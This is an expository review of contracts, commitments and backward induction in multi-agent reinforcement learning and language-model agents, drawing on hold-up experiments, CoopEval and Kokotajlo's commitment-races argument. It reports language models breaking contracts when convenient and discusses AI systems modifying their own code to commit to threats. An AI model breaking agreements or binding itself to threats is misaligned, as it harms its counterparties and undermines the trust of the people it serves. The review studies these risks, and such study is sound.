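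The new agents learned unaided, but the principal had already fixed its payments so that following its recommendations was the best policy whatever the other agent did. The design was also fragile, because an SPE contract pays an agent just enough to make it indifferent, so even a small error can change what the agent does. On a 3×3 grid, the agents found policies that earned them 5–10% more than the recommended ones, and the total reward fell short. Raising the payments by 10% of the total reward solved the problem.

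More recent systems also restrict the contracts or have the equilibrium calculation built in. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) trains a principal and several agents by adjusting their policies directly towards higher reward, but it uses only linear contracts, which pay a fixed share. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) designs contracts with a system that includes a component for calculating the agents' equilibrium.

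*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent understands its environment. The principal guesses the agent's beliefs, calculates contracts from that guess by backward induction, and updates the guess after watching the agent act. The agent always chooses what is best according to its own beliefs, so the equilibrium reasoning is again built into the training.

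In simulations with known beliefs, the principal promised more when the agent was mistaken, but paid less and earned more. For example, suppose an action costs the agent 0.4 and leads to a rare outcome 5% of the time, but the agent believes it does so 20% of the time. If the principal promises 2 for that outcome, the agent expects to break even, but it receives only 0.1 on average, for a net loss of 0.3.

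### Contracts that anyone can veto

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the players make contracts with each other. One player proposes payments that depend on the state and on everyone's actions, and can add payments for signing. The contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it; otherwise, they play the original game.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under the proposed contract, a player who defects pays the other 1.5. A lone defector and a lone cooperator then each get −1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Both accept, because −1 is better than the −2 they would get without a contract. The proposer could also keep the whole gain by charging the other player 1 to sign.

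Christoffersen and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that every SPE maximises the total payoff if the range of possible contracts is wide enough. Let $W^*$ be the highest possible total and $v_j$ what player $j$ would get without a contract. Players veto anything that gives them less than $v_j$, so proposer $i$ can get at most

$$W^*-\sum_{j\ne i} v_j.$$

The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that heavily fines any departure from the best joint plan and uses signing payments to leave every other player with exactly $v_j$. A contract with a lower total payoff would leave less for the proposer. The other players can't veto in equilibrium when they are indifferent, because the proposer could then win their acceptance by offering slightly more, and it would have no best offer since a smaller extra amount would always work too.

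This argument has a gap. Players vote simultaneously and a contract needs unanimous approval, so if two players always vote no, neither can change the result alone. Rejecting every contract can therefore also be part of an SPE as the paper defines it. The theorem needs the added assumption that players vote as if their own vote were decisive. Learners may not do this, since a vote that never changes the result gives them no feedback.

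### Why a veto changes Jackson and Wilkie's result

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, everyone makes promises and nobody can refuse them. Column could therefore gain in the Row and Column game by paying Row to play T, even though this left Row worse off and lowered their total payoff.

With a veto, Row would reject this contract and keep 10. Column's best proposal would then be that Row plays T, Column plays R, and Column pays Row 1. Row would get 10 and Column 12, and their total of 22 would be the highest in the game. So the veto protects Row and makes the outcome efficient, although Column would rather make a promise that Row can't refuse.

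Christoffersen and colleagues show that with two proposers instead of one, a subgame perfect equilibrium can be inefficient, because a player may distort their play beforehand to improve what they would get by rejecting the other's proposal.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, let every player make promises. They show that if each player can then void all the promises, any outcome with the highest total payoff can occur in an SPE, provided that it leaves everyone better off than some equilibrium of the original game. They consider this veto unrealistic for binding contracts, so they also study bargaining in which players make small promises over many rounds and continue only if everyone agrees.

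In one example, two players get 0 each in the original equilibrium, while another outcome would give them 10 and −3. Player 1 promises player 2 one unit per round for that outcome. After six rounds, it is worth 4 and 3, and both choose it. If either player departs from the plan, bargaining stops and they return to the original equilibrium, which a single promise is too small to upset. Inefficient equilibria can remain, though, and Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that players may not find the efficient ones. (*CoopEval* (2026) also describes a move in later research towards small successive payments and contracts that players must accept.)

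### How training order affected the results

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents with PPO on five tasks. In one task, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if someone removes waste from a river, but removing waste earns no reward. The contracts were much simpler than those in the theorem. The researchers wrote a payment rule for each task, and the proposer chose a single number. In Cleanup, this number was a payment of 0 to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed.

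In ordinary training, agents learned to propose contracts, vote on them and play the game all at the same time. This worked well in a prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game, but fell short in Cleanup with four or eight agents and in Harvest, where agents can deplete a shared supply of apples. This is probably because agents took a long time to learn how to respond to a contract. A proposer gets no benefit from offering to pay for cleaning until other agents have learned to clean in return, and by then it may have stopped making the offer.

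Their alternative, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), splits training into two phases. For the first nine-tenths of training, it imposes random contracts and the agents learn only how to play under them. It then freezes those policies while the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept. To encourage exploration, it counts the votes of at most two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer.

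MOCA therefore imposes the order of backward induction. In Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic task, it matched or beat, often by a wide margin, a single controller trained to maximise total reward, except in two-agent Harvest, where apples were plentiful and selfish agents did best. But in the public-goods game, ordinary contract training did better than MOCA, probably because good play was easy to learn there and the proposer's early estimates of a contract's value were more reliable.

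These comparisons measure total reward, not how close the agents are to a subgame perfect equilibrium. A central controller could in principle copy anything the contracting agents did, so when they earned more than it did, the controller was clearly not optimal and its reward is a poor benchmark for theirs.

### Commitments without payments

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Markov Commitment Game, in which agents make binding agreements without paying each other. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, they must carry out their proposals. Otherwise, each acts freely.

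In the prisoner's dilemma, the option to commit makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, because refusing to commit leads to mutual defection. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if one agent always refuses to commit, the other's willingness to commit has no effect.

Zhu and colleagues trained agents with differentiable commitment learning. When an agent adjusts its proposals, it takes into account how the change would affect the others' decisions to commit. It works this out from the others' policies or its own estimates of them. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting freely.

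The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, which gave them a total payoff of −2. They still defected when they had no agreement. When they had to estimate each other's policies, their behaviour fluctuated more at first but settled into the same pattern. With the penalty, the method also worked in public-goods games with up to ten players, who agreed on joint proposals more than 99% of the time.

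In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, independent PPO agents and MOCA both ended in mutual defection, for a total payoff of −4. Christoffersen and colleagues had reported that MOCA solved the same game with every payoff 3 higher. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a specially designed contract space and hand-written rules, which suggests that MOCA's earlier success depended on more than training order.

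In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the agents simultaneously learned to propose, commit and act. But the training built in some foresight by accounting for how agents' proposals would change other agents' decisions, which ordinary learners don't do.

In another of their games, no single-step agreement benefits both agents. One gets 2 and the other gets −1 if they choose different actions, and both get 0 if they choose the same one. Agents that could commit to several steps at once learned to take turns getting the 2, so each averaged 0.5 per step.

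### Selling advice

*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) comes closer to unaided learning. In its first experiment, a professor recommends students to a recruiter. One-third of the students are strong, and only the professor knows which. The recruiter gets 1 for hiring a strong student and −1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor gets 1 whenever the recruiter hires. In theory, the professor should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. The recruiter is then just willing to follow the recommendations, which gives the professor an average of 0.67 and the recruiter an average of 0.

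The two agents learned separately, each from its own rewards. The professor announced a policy and kept it for 50 students, which gave the recruiter time to respond. The professor learned to recommend all the strong students and 45% of the weak ones, or to do the reverse, so that *not* recommending a student was the good sign. The professor's reward averaged 0.54 and the recruiter's averaged 0.06.

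Sreenivas and Larson then let the professor demand a share of the recruiter's reward. If the recruiter refused, it got no information about the student. The professor's average reward rose to 0.55 and the recruiter's fell to 0.02. The professor had little to gain from the demand because the recommendations already left the recruiter with almost no reward.

The combined reward fell from 0.60 to 0.57, possibly because a recruiter who refuses a contract does best by hiring nobody. The professor's reward rose by 0.01, which is too little to mean much. The professor had 108 options in the contract experiment, which implies a coarser choice of recommendation policies than before. This alone could explain the difference.

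Contracts made a much larger difference in their second experiment, where a receiver collects apples and diamonds on a 10×10 grid. The receiver wants only apples and sees only nearby cells, while a sender sees the whole grid and can recommend moves. The researchers gave the sender the best navigation policies for both agents, so it had to learn only whose interests to serve with its advice and what share of the receiver's reward to demand.

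| How far the receiver sees | What the sender wants | No contracts: sender, receiver | Contracts: sender, receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 cell** | Apples | 53.7, 53.7 | 78.5, 6.3 |
| **1 cell** | Both equally | 49.5, 33.2 | 69.3, 5.5 |
| **1 cell** | Diamonds | 47.7, −6.3 | 34.8, −3.4 |
| **5 cells** | Apples | 53.7, 53.7 | 81.0, 20.1 |
| **5 cells** | Both equally | 32.2, 46.6 | 56.7, 20.8 |
| **5 cells** | Diamonds | −3.4, 35.3 | 6.5, 20.2 |

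When the receiver sees five cells and both agents want apples, the receiver averages 11.7 without advice and 53.7 with good advice. The sender can demand a share in steps of 20%. A demand of 60% leaves the receiver with about 21.5, which is more than it gets without advice, but a demand of 80% leaves it with only 10.7. Backward induction therefore predicts a demand of 60%, and the sender learned to make that demand.

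A receiver that sees only one cell averages a reward of −20.8 without advice, so it should accept even if the sender demands its whole reward. The sender learned to demand at least 80%, but the receiver then collected about 64 apples per episode instead of 75. This may be because a receiver that gives up its whole reward has no incentive to follow good advice.

Contracts even lowered the sender's average reward, from 47.7 to 34.8, when the sender wanted only diamonds and the receiver saw one cell. Without contracts, the receiver always got the sender's advice and often followed it to diamonds, but contracts let the receiver refuse the advice altogether.

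## Do people and language-model agents play contract games as backward induction predicts?

Simple learners learn a game's payoffs by playing it, while people and language models can also read the rules and think ahead before their first move. People follow backward induction only partly, and ten rounds of experience make little difference. The newest language-model agents follow it almost exactly, at least in a single game whose rules are explained to them.

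### Fairness or slow learning?

In ultimatum experiments, proposers usually offer far more than the minimum, and responders refuse low offers. Responders may dislike unfairness, so that refusing can be their best choice, or they may not yet have learned that refusing costs them money. Ordinary experiments can't easily separate the two explanations, since Gale and colleagues' simulated players arrived at generous offers without caring about fairness.

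Andreoni and Blanchard (2006), in *Testing subgame perfection apart from fairness in ultimatum games*, designed a version of the game that removes fairness as a motive. Ten proposers and ten responders divided 100 chips once a day for ten days. Each proposer named an offer, each responder named the lowest offer they would accept, and the experimenters matched every offer with every responder. In one version, players earned their average result in money. In the tournament version, each player's prize depended only on their rank among the ten players in the same role. A greedy offer in the tournament doesn't reduce the responders' prizes, and a responder who refuses it can only fall in the ranking.

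With ordinary payment, responders' average minimum stayed near 20% throughout. In the tournament, it was about the same for five rounds, then fell to about 10% by the last round. Andreoni and Blanchard therefore attribute roughly half of the final gap between responders' behaviour and the SPE to fairness and half to imperfect learning. This split is rough because each version had only 20 responders over two sessions, and the ranking scheme may have confused people, which would make fairness look less important than it is.

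The proposers were less consistent. In the first session, tournament offers fell to about 20% of the chips, half the usual level. In the second, they ended near 50%, although responders' average minimum was almost the same. The spread of those minimums was nearly twice as large in the second session, so the most profitable offer varied widely from day to day. This fits Gale and colleagues' argument that noisy responders keep proposers from learning to make low offers, though two sessions are weak evidence.

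With ordinary payment, neither side moved towards the subgame perfect equilibrium over the ten days. If these players were learning as quickly as those in the tournament, they weren't acting on what they learned.

Repeated games require a longer chain of reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both players should defect in that round, so they should also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that half a century of experiments had not settled whether cooperation declines with experience, as this reasoning suggests. They combined earlier data with a new experiment and found that the parameters of the repeated game significantly affect how much people cooperate at first, whereas backward induction predicts defection from the first round in all of these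 games.

### A computer that plays the equilibrium against people

If people depart from backward induction, an agent that follows it might do badly against them. *Human–computer negotiation in a three player market setting* (Haim, Gal and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 500 students in Israel, the United States and China. In the game, a customer uses coloured chips to cross a board towards one of two service providers. If the customer reaches a provider, both earn 150 points. Each chip a player still holds is worth 5 points.

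The providers compete by offering trades, and the important trades are commitments. A provider might give the customer 40 chips in return for the 11 the customer would need to reach the rival. After that trade, the customer can't reach the rival even if the rival gives the customer all its chips.

The researchers found a subgame perfect equilibrium of this game and programmed an agent to play it. As the customer, the agent averaged 403 points in Israel, 383 in the United States and 365 in China, while people in the same role averaged 294, 279 and 231. Part of the gap arose because many people never reached either provider, though they started with enough chips to do so. Even those who did averaged only 288 to 315. The agent also asked for many more chips than people did when bargaining.

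Playing the SPE worked less well for providers. Competition between two rational providers raises the offer to those 40 chips for 11, which leaves the winner with 205 points, 5 more than it started with. Human rivals competed much less hard, so the agent gave away more than it had to and did not score significantly better than people.

A second version of the agent was risk-averse and allowed for the chance that the customer would never arrive. It offered 26 chips in Israel and 19 in China, and it outscored people in both countries. In a further 16 games in Israel, a third version offered 21 chips, based on what people had accepted before, and did better still. So the equilibrium was a good starting point, but the agent gained by learning how people really behave. (Participants received a flat fee whatever they scored, so some of their mistakes may reflect a lack of interest.)

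The same approach failed in a negotiation between two parties. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes an SPE agent that negotiated with people in a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. The agent never compromised, the people became frustrated, and the talks often ended without agreement. Competition probably explains much of the difference, because a provider who turns down the customer out of annoyance risks losing them to a rival, whereas a frustrated negotiator in a two-party dispute can punish the agent by refusing to settle.

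### The hold-up problem

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between people and language models in a contract game. It studies the hold-up problem, in which one party must spend money on a deal before the two sides agree on a price.

A seller has one unit that only one buyer wants. The unit is worth $10,000 to the buyer as it stands. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt it to the buyer's needs, which makes it worth $22,000, a net gain of $4,000. But once the seller has spent the $8,000, the buyer can offer a price of $1,000. The seller accepts, because accepting means losing $7,000 and refusing means losing $8,000. A seller who foresees this doesn't adapt the unit.

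An option contract that gives the buyer the right to buy at 15 can solve the problem. The buyer will use it only if the unit is worth more than 15, so the seller has to adapt to make the sale, and earns 15 − 8 = 7. This fails if the buyer can let the option lapse and then name a new price, because the buyer will again offer 1, and the seller is no better off than without a contract.

Yao and colleagues compared five sets of rules. Four come from a laboratory experiment that the economists Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011. People in that experiment played for money, with the same numbers in euros. The percentages give the share of pairs in which the deal went ahead and the seller adapted.

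| Rules | What happens after the seller's decision | Backward induction | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | Buyer names a price | No investment | 41.5% | 0% |
| **Reference price** | The same, with 15 mentioned as a typical price | No investment | Not tested | 0% |
| **Fixed price** | Sale at 15, adapted or not | No investment | 23.4% | 0% |
| **Option** | Buyer buys at 15, or there is no sale | Investment | 90.9% | 100% |
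| **Renegotiable option** | Buyer buys at 15 or names a new price | No investment | 67.2% | 0% |

The renegotiable option raised investment among people from 41.5% to 67.2%, although in theory it should have had no effect. Ordinary concern for the other person's payoff can't explain the rise, because the buyer can be just as generous without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the price in the contract becomes a benchmark for what each side feels entitled to.

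### What the agents did

Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol act as agents for companies. They told each agent to maximise its company's profit and gave it the full rules and payoffs. They wrote 96 business scenarios and ran each one under all five sets of rules with three pairings of the models, for 1,440 games in total.

The sellers adapted in all 288 games with the plain option, but in none of the 864 games that had a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract. Every buyer refused to sign the fixed-price contract, correctly foreseeing that signing would mean paying 15 for a unit worth 10. In contrast, 46 of 64 human pairs signed it. Buyers who could name their own price offered 0 or 1, except for two slightly higher offers.

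The games are all the same game presented in 96 business settings, so the evidence is narrower than their number suggests. The agents almost always made the same choices, which shows that the wording hardly mattered. The human figures also come from a separate study with different instructions and incentives. Still, differences in procedure alone seem unlikely to explain the gap between 67% and zero.

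Because they followed the theory, the agents also never captured the gain of 4 that most human pairs got by adapting under the renegotiable option.

Each agent played a single game and carried nothing over from other games, so none of this is learning by repetition. These sellers worked out from the stated payoffs how buyers would respond. One Opus seller explained that the buyer would gain more by declining the option and offering about 0, which the seller would then accept. A simple learner in the seller's place would have to adapt and lose money, perhaps many times, before it found out how buyers respond.

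### Decisions that play never reached

Since no seller adapted without a firm option, the main games never showed what a buyer would pay for an adapted unit. The sellers might have been too pessimistic about the price. Yao and colleagues therefore told new buyers that the seller had adapted. No buyer used the renegotiable option, and none offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22.

They also continued the conversations of buyers who had already agreed to take part or signed a contract. Sol again offered 0 or 1. Opus was sometimes more generous, offering at least the cost of adapting in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. But buyers played by either model offered, on average, at most 1.43 more for an adapted unit than for an unadapted one. A seller who adapted would have lost more than 6 on average, so the sellers were right to be pessimistic.

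Investment could still survive if sellers refused any price below their costs, much as the threat of refusal supports generous offers in the ultimatum game. Yao and colleagues tested this by telling 768 sellers that they had adapted and that the buyer was now offering either 1 or half the cost. All 768 accepted, so none felt entitled enough to the contract price to give up the money on offer.

The only sign of it was weak and appeared when sellers lost nothing by refusing. In games where agents gave no written reasons, Opus sellers rejected 21 of 65 offers of 0 under the renegotiable option, compared with 2 of 96 without a contract.

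The agents matched the predicted outcome in the main games, and they also mostly made the predicted choices at nodes that those games never reached.

### Reasoning or recall?

The hold-up problem is a textbook topic, so the agents might have reproduced a memorised answer. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models generally handle well-known games by retrieving and recombining worked solutions from their training text, whereas people approximate a solution with limited mental effort. In support, Teo cites comparisons in which models play closer to the theory than people do, including an ultimatum game study where stronger reasoning moved agents towards the theoretical solution and away from human results.

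Yao and colleagues tested the simplest form of this idea by changing the numbers. An agent that remembered only that options protect investment would adapt at any option price. One that compared the price only with its cost would adapt whenever the price was higher. Both rules give the right answer with the original numbers.

They fail at other prices. If the unadapted unit were worth 18 to the buyer instead of 10, the buyer would use an option at 15 anyway, so adapting would only add to the seller's costs. In another new case, adapting would win a sale at 21 but cost the seller 30. The researchers also set some prices above the value of the adapted unit, so that the buyer would never buy.

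Across these cases, 185 sellers reached a decision where adapting would lower their profit, and 184 of them declined to adapt. The exception was an Opus seller who expected to renegotiate the price, although the contract ruled that out. When the new price made adapting profitable, every seller adapted.

Letting the *seller* name the price reversed the pattern. Without a contract, all sellers adapted the unit, because they could charge 21 or 22 for it. With the renegotiable option, none did, because the buyer would have used the option to get an adapted unit for 15, leaving the seller with 7, while the seller could charge about 10 for an unadapted one. An agent that had only memorised a general claim about contracts and investment would be unlikely to get both cases right. The agents may well have learned backward induction from textbooks, but they could apply it to numbers they had not seen.

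The results also held when Yao and colleagues changed the setup. They removed the order to maximise profit, the payoff formulas and the statement that the deal was a one-off. They let agents reply without giving reasons or act through software tools. They also tried a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and had Opus play against itself. Across all these games, 5,194 sellers decided whether to adapt under rules where theory predicts they won't, and only two adapted. One was a DeepSeek seller who expected the buyer to pay the full 22, but the buyer offered 1 and the seller lost 7.

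All the agents still played a company's sales or purchasing agent, a role that strongly hints they should care about money. They could not send each other messages, and renegotiation was limited to a single final offer. Longer bargaining or a continuing relationship might give a renegotiable contract some force.

### Repeated play

Games with many rounds are harder because an agent may have to form and revise beliefs about its opponent. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents in an infinitely repeated game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if they correctly update their beliefs about the other players' strategies as they observe play, and if their own choices become nearly optimal given those beliefs.

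An agent can meet the second condition by picking one hypothesis about its opponent at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and responding to that. It doesn't have to find the best response to everything it believes. As evidence accumulates, the likely hypotheses come to predict the opponent's actual play, so the agent's responses improve. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact optimisation does. The proof also requires agents to give the truth some weight at the start, and it excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

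How far ahead an agent plans makes a large difference. An agent that only predicts the next move and responds to it will approach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, an agent must consider how its current choice affects later rounds. Kang tested both kinds of agent and the unmodified model in five repeated games, using Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. The results matched the theory. But the successful agent followed a procedure that required the model to infer a strategy and evaluate plans against it, so the results are weaker evidence about what models do unaided.

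Like Fudenberg and He's result for patient learners, the theorem does not establish subgame perfection, because it covers only the path that play actually takes.

Other evidence suggests that some models hardly reason through repeated games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses the level-k model of limited reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and each higher-level player responds as well as possible to players one level below. The standard example is a contest to guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level-1 players guess about 33 and level-2 players about 22. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0. In the original experiment, people guessed about 37 on average.

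A static level-k player keeps the same level of reasoning throughout the game, whatever happens. Teo looked for this behavior in a public-goods game with ten rounds and four players, where each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player. A selfish player contributes nothing. People start by contributing about half of their tokens, then contribute about 0.9 fewer tokens each round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average.

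The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as theory suggests. But when Teo told it that the current round was the last, it nearly always kept contributing as before. Teo concludes that the model recognises the general type of game and doesn't work backwards from the end.

That conclusion probably applies only to weaker models. All the models tested were from the older Qwen 2.5 family, with at most 32 billion parameters, and Teo notes that stronger models in another benchmark do defect in the last round. Level also did not always rise with size, since the largest model always guessed 44.4 in the guessing contest, higher than several smaller ones. The hold-up results suggest that newer models have largely overcome this limit, although the two studies used different games.

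### Contracts that agents write themselves

The researchers wrote the contracts in the hold-up study, but *CoopEval* let language models propose their own in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent suggested a set of payments, the group voted, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. The benchmark compared contracts with three alternatives: repeating the game, showing players each other's past behaviour, and letting players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played with instructions to maximise their own points.

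The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models gradually replace less successful ones.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, with full histories** | 23% | Not calculated |
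| **Reputation, with partners' own past only** | 32% | Not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Backward induction doesn't predict this ranking. *CoopEval* proves that, when players are likely enough to meet again, repetition, reputation with full histories, mediators and contracts can each support full cooperation in an SPE. Universal defection remains an SPE in these dilemmas.

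Contracts probably did best because they leave agents the least to work out. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, so an agent that had accepted one did not have to predict the others' behaviour. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to use a mediator even when it would have helped them. Simple learners likewise coped better with direct rewards than with the outsider's offer in the Row and Column game.

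The gains from contracts were unequal. One version of Gemini averaged 114%, more than it would have received under full cooperation, so part of its gain came at its partners' expense. GPT-4o averaged 45%. The improvement after selection came from changing which models were playing, so it doesn't show that any agent learned from experience.

*CoopEval* enforced its contracts automatically, but agents that can break their agreements often do. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language models negotiate contracts in ordinary language and then carry them out. The models negotiated worse deals than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions, left out useful conditions, and broke their contracts when it was convenient. Backward induction predicts that selfish players will break a contract whenever they do better by breaking it than by keeping it.

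### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies has an outsider make the same binding offer to a language-model agent round after round. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes prompts in which the other player promises payment for a particular action. *M3-BENCH* (2026) has pairs of agents play repeated games with loans, defaults and breaches of contract. In both, the players make offers and agreements only with each other.

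The hold-up results suggest that if an outsider made a single offer in the Row and Column game, an agent like Opus 5.5 or Sol playing Row would probably pay the fee, although the simulated learners refused. Seeing why Row should pay takes about as much foresight as seeing why the seller shouldn't adapt in the hold-up game.

Repetition makes the prediction much less certain. Each refusal costs the outsider money, so an agent that plans ahead might refuse at first in the hope that the offers stop. Even if Kang's theorem extended to this game, it would not determine which outcome to expect, because both paying and refusing can be Nash equilibrium outcomes.

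## How should an agent respond to an offer or threat designed to change its choice?

An agent that always picks its best available option gives others a reason to change its options. In the Row and Column game, Row gets 7 if it pays the outsider's fee of 3 and 6 if it refuses, and the outsider loses 2 if Row refuses. Row does better by paying once the offer is made, but the outsider made the offer only because it expected Row to pay. If it had expected Row to refuse, it would not have made the offer, and Row would have kept its original 10.

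### Refusing often enough to deter

Suppose Row accepts with probability $a$ and the outsider knows this. The outsider then expects to earn

$$3a-2(1-a)=5a-2,$$

which is negative if $a$ is below 0.4. Row averages $7a+6(1-a)=6+a$ when the offer comes.

| Row's policy | Row, if the offer comes | Outsider, if the offer comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Always pay** | 7 | 3 |
| **Pay 40% of the time** | 6.4 | 0 |
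| **Pay 30% of the time** | 6.3 | −0.5 |
| **Never pay** | 6 | −2 |

So Row can make the offer unprofitable without refusing every time, but it then averages less than 6.4 whenever the offer comes anyway. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many offers it prevents. If an agent that always pays always gets an offer, never paying is better for Row than always paying as long as it prevents more than a quarter of the offers. Paying just under 40% of the time has to prevent only about a sixth of them, but an outsider who slightly overestimates Row's willingness to pay will still make the offer.

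Accepting with a fixed probability also fails if the outsider can change the terms. With a fee of $c_1$ and a threatened payment of $c_2$, the outsider loses money on average only if the acceptance probability $a$ is below $c_2/(c_1+c_2)$. This limit is about 25% for a fee of 3 and a threatened payment just above 1. With the same payment and the largest fee that backward induction allows, almost 5, it is about 17%. A Row that accepted 30% of all offers would therefore still attract offers with terms like these.

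Refusal does not deter everyone either, because Column would profit from making the same offer even if Row refused. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished threats, which would hurt both sides if carried out, from warnings, which would hurt only the recipient. In this sense, the outsider's offer contains a threat and Column's contains a warning.

Row could deter both offers if Column trusted Row to refuse them and still play B, because neither Column nor an outsider would then gain from making one. But Row would have to bind itself not to switch to T, as it does by contract in one of the earlier defences.

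Once the offer has arrived, all these policies require Row to do something that backward induction rules out. Parfit argued that it can be rational to make yourself someone who ignores threats, even though ignoring a particular threat may then be irrational. The simulated learners refused without any such plan. Ramírez and colleagues conclude that an outsider would do better not to make them the offer, so a known habit of refusing might still let them keep 10.

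### The race to commit first

Row wants the outsider to learn Row's policy before making an offer. The outsider would rather commit to the offer first, so that Row's policy can no longer deter it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this kind of pressure to commit first could be dangerous among advanced AI systems.

Agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences, and ignore how they came to face the choice, give in to credible threats. They also make threats when they expect others to give in. An agent that commits first can therefore control what the others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so the first to throw out their steering wheel wins.

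An agent counts as committing first if it commits before learning what the other agent has committed to. If it studies its opponents before committing, it may discover a commitment that it then has to give in to. This gives it a reason to commit while it still knows little, which is also when it is most likely to choose badly. Two agents can even make incompatible commitments without knowing about each other.

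In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullying, but one uses the Nash bargaining solution to decide which demands are excessive and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose they have to divide 10 units, and the second system can use at most 6. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains and gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the first gets 6.25 and the second gets 3.75. If the first system uses Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second uses Nash, the first could sincerely think it deserves 6.25, while the second would fight any demand above 5.

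One objection is that capable systems would foresee this, but Kokotajlo replies that they have an incentive to commit before they become wise enough to do so. People rarely carry out destructive threats, but AI systems might do so more often, because people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and is unsure how serious the problem is.

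The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that sensible agents can avoid the race to commit first. Suppose someone demands $6 out of $10 and you think $5 is fair. If you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, the demand earns them slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by asking for more than $5. Committing earlier doesn't help them, because your answer doesn't depend on who committed first. Row's 40% limit follows the same logic, with the outcome under no offer counted as the fair one.

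This reply works well against someone who is only trying to make money, but it depends on what each side considers fair. A person who sincerely believes they deserve $6 may keep demanding it. You both then lose the whole $10 about one time in six, and you average about $3.33 instead of the $4 you would get by always accepting. The other side can reason the same way and punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Each side is then trying to make the other adapt, and Yudkowsky's rule doesn't settle which should.

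Conditional commitments might help. In its 2019 research agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation considers agents that commit to carry out a threat only if the other agent rejects a particular split. Suppose two agents want a prize worth 1. If only one commits to a threat, it gets the whole prize. If neither does, they share it equally, and if both do, each loses 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each commits a third of the time and averages 1/3. Both would therefore prefer to commit to any split that gives each more than 1/3. But they still have to choose the same split, which brings back the disagreement about fairness.

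### Reducing the cost of disagreement

*Safe Pareto improvements* are meant to make a failure to agree less destructive without changing the agents' demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who can either demand the desert or give it up, with or without military backing. If both demand it with military backing, the countries go to war.

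Even without knowing how their representatives will play, the countries can instruct them not to use the armies and to treat two conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. In cases where they would have gone to war, they now only make conflicting demands, which does the countries no harm.

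If $\Gamma$ is the original game, $\Gamma^s$ the new one and $\Pi$ the outcome that the representatives reach, the change is a safe Pareto improvement when

$$u_i(\Pi(\Gamma^s))\ge u_i(\Pi(\Gamma))\quad\text{for every player } i,$$

with certainty, measured by the players' original payoffs. The example requires two assumptions. Representatives must ignore strategies that are always worse than some alternative, and they must play games with the same structure in the same way. The countries don't have to agree on a fair division or estimate the probability of war.

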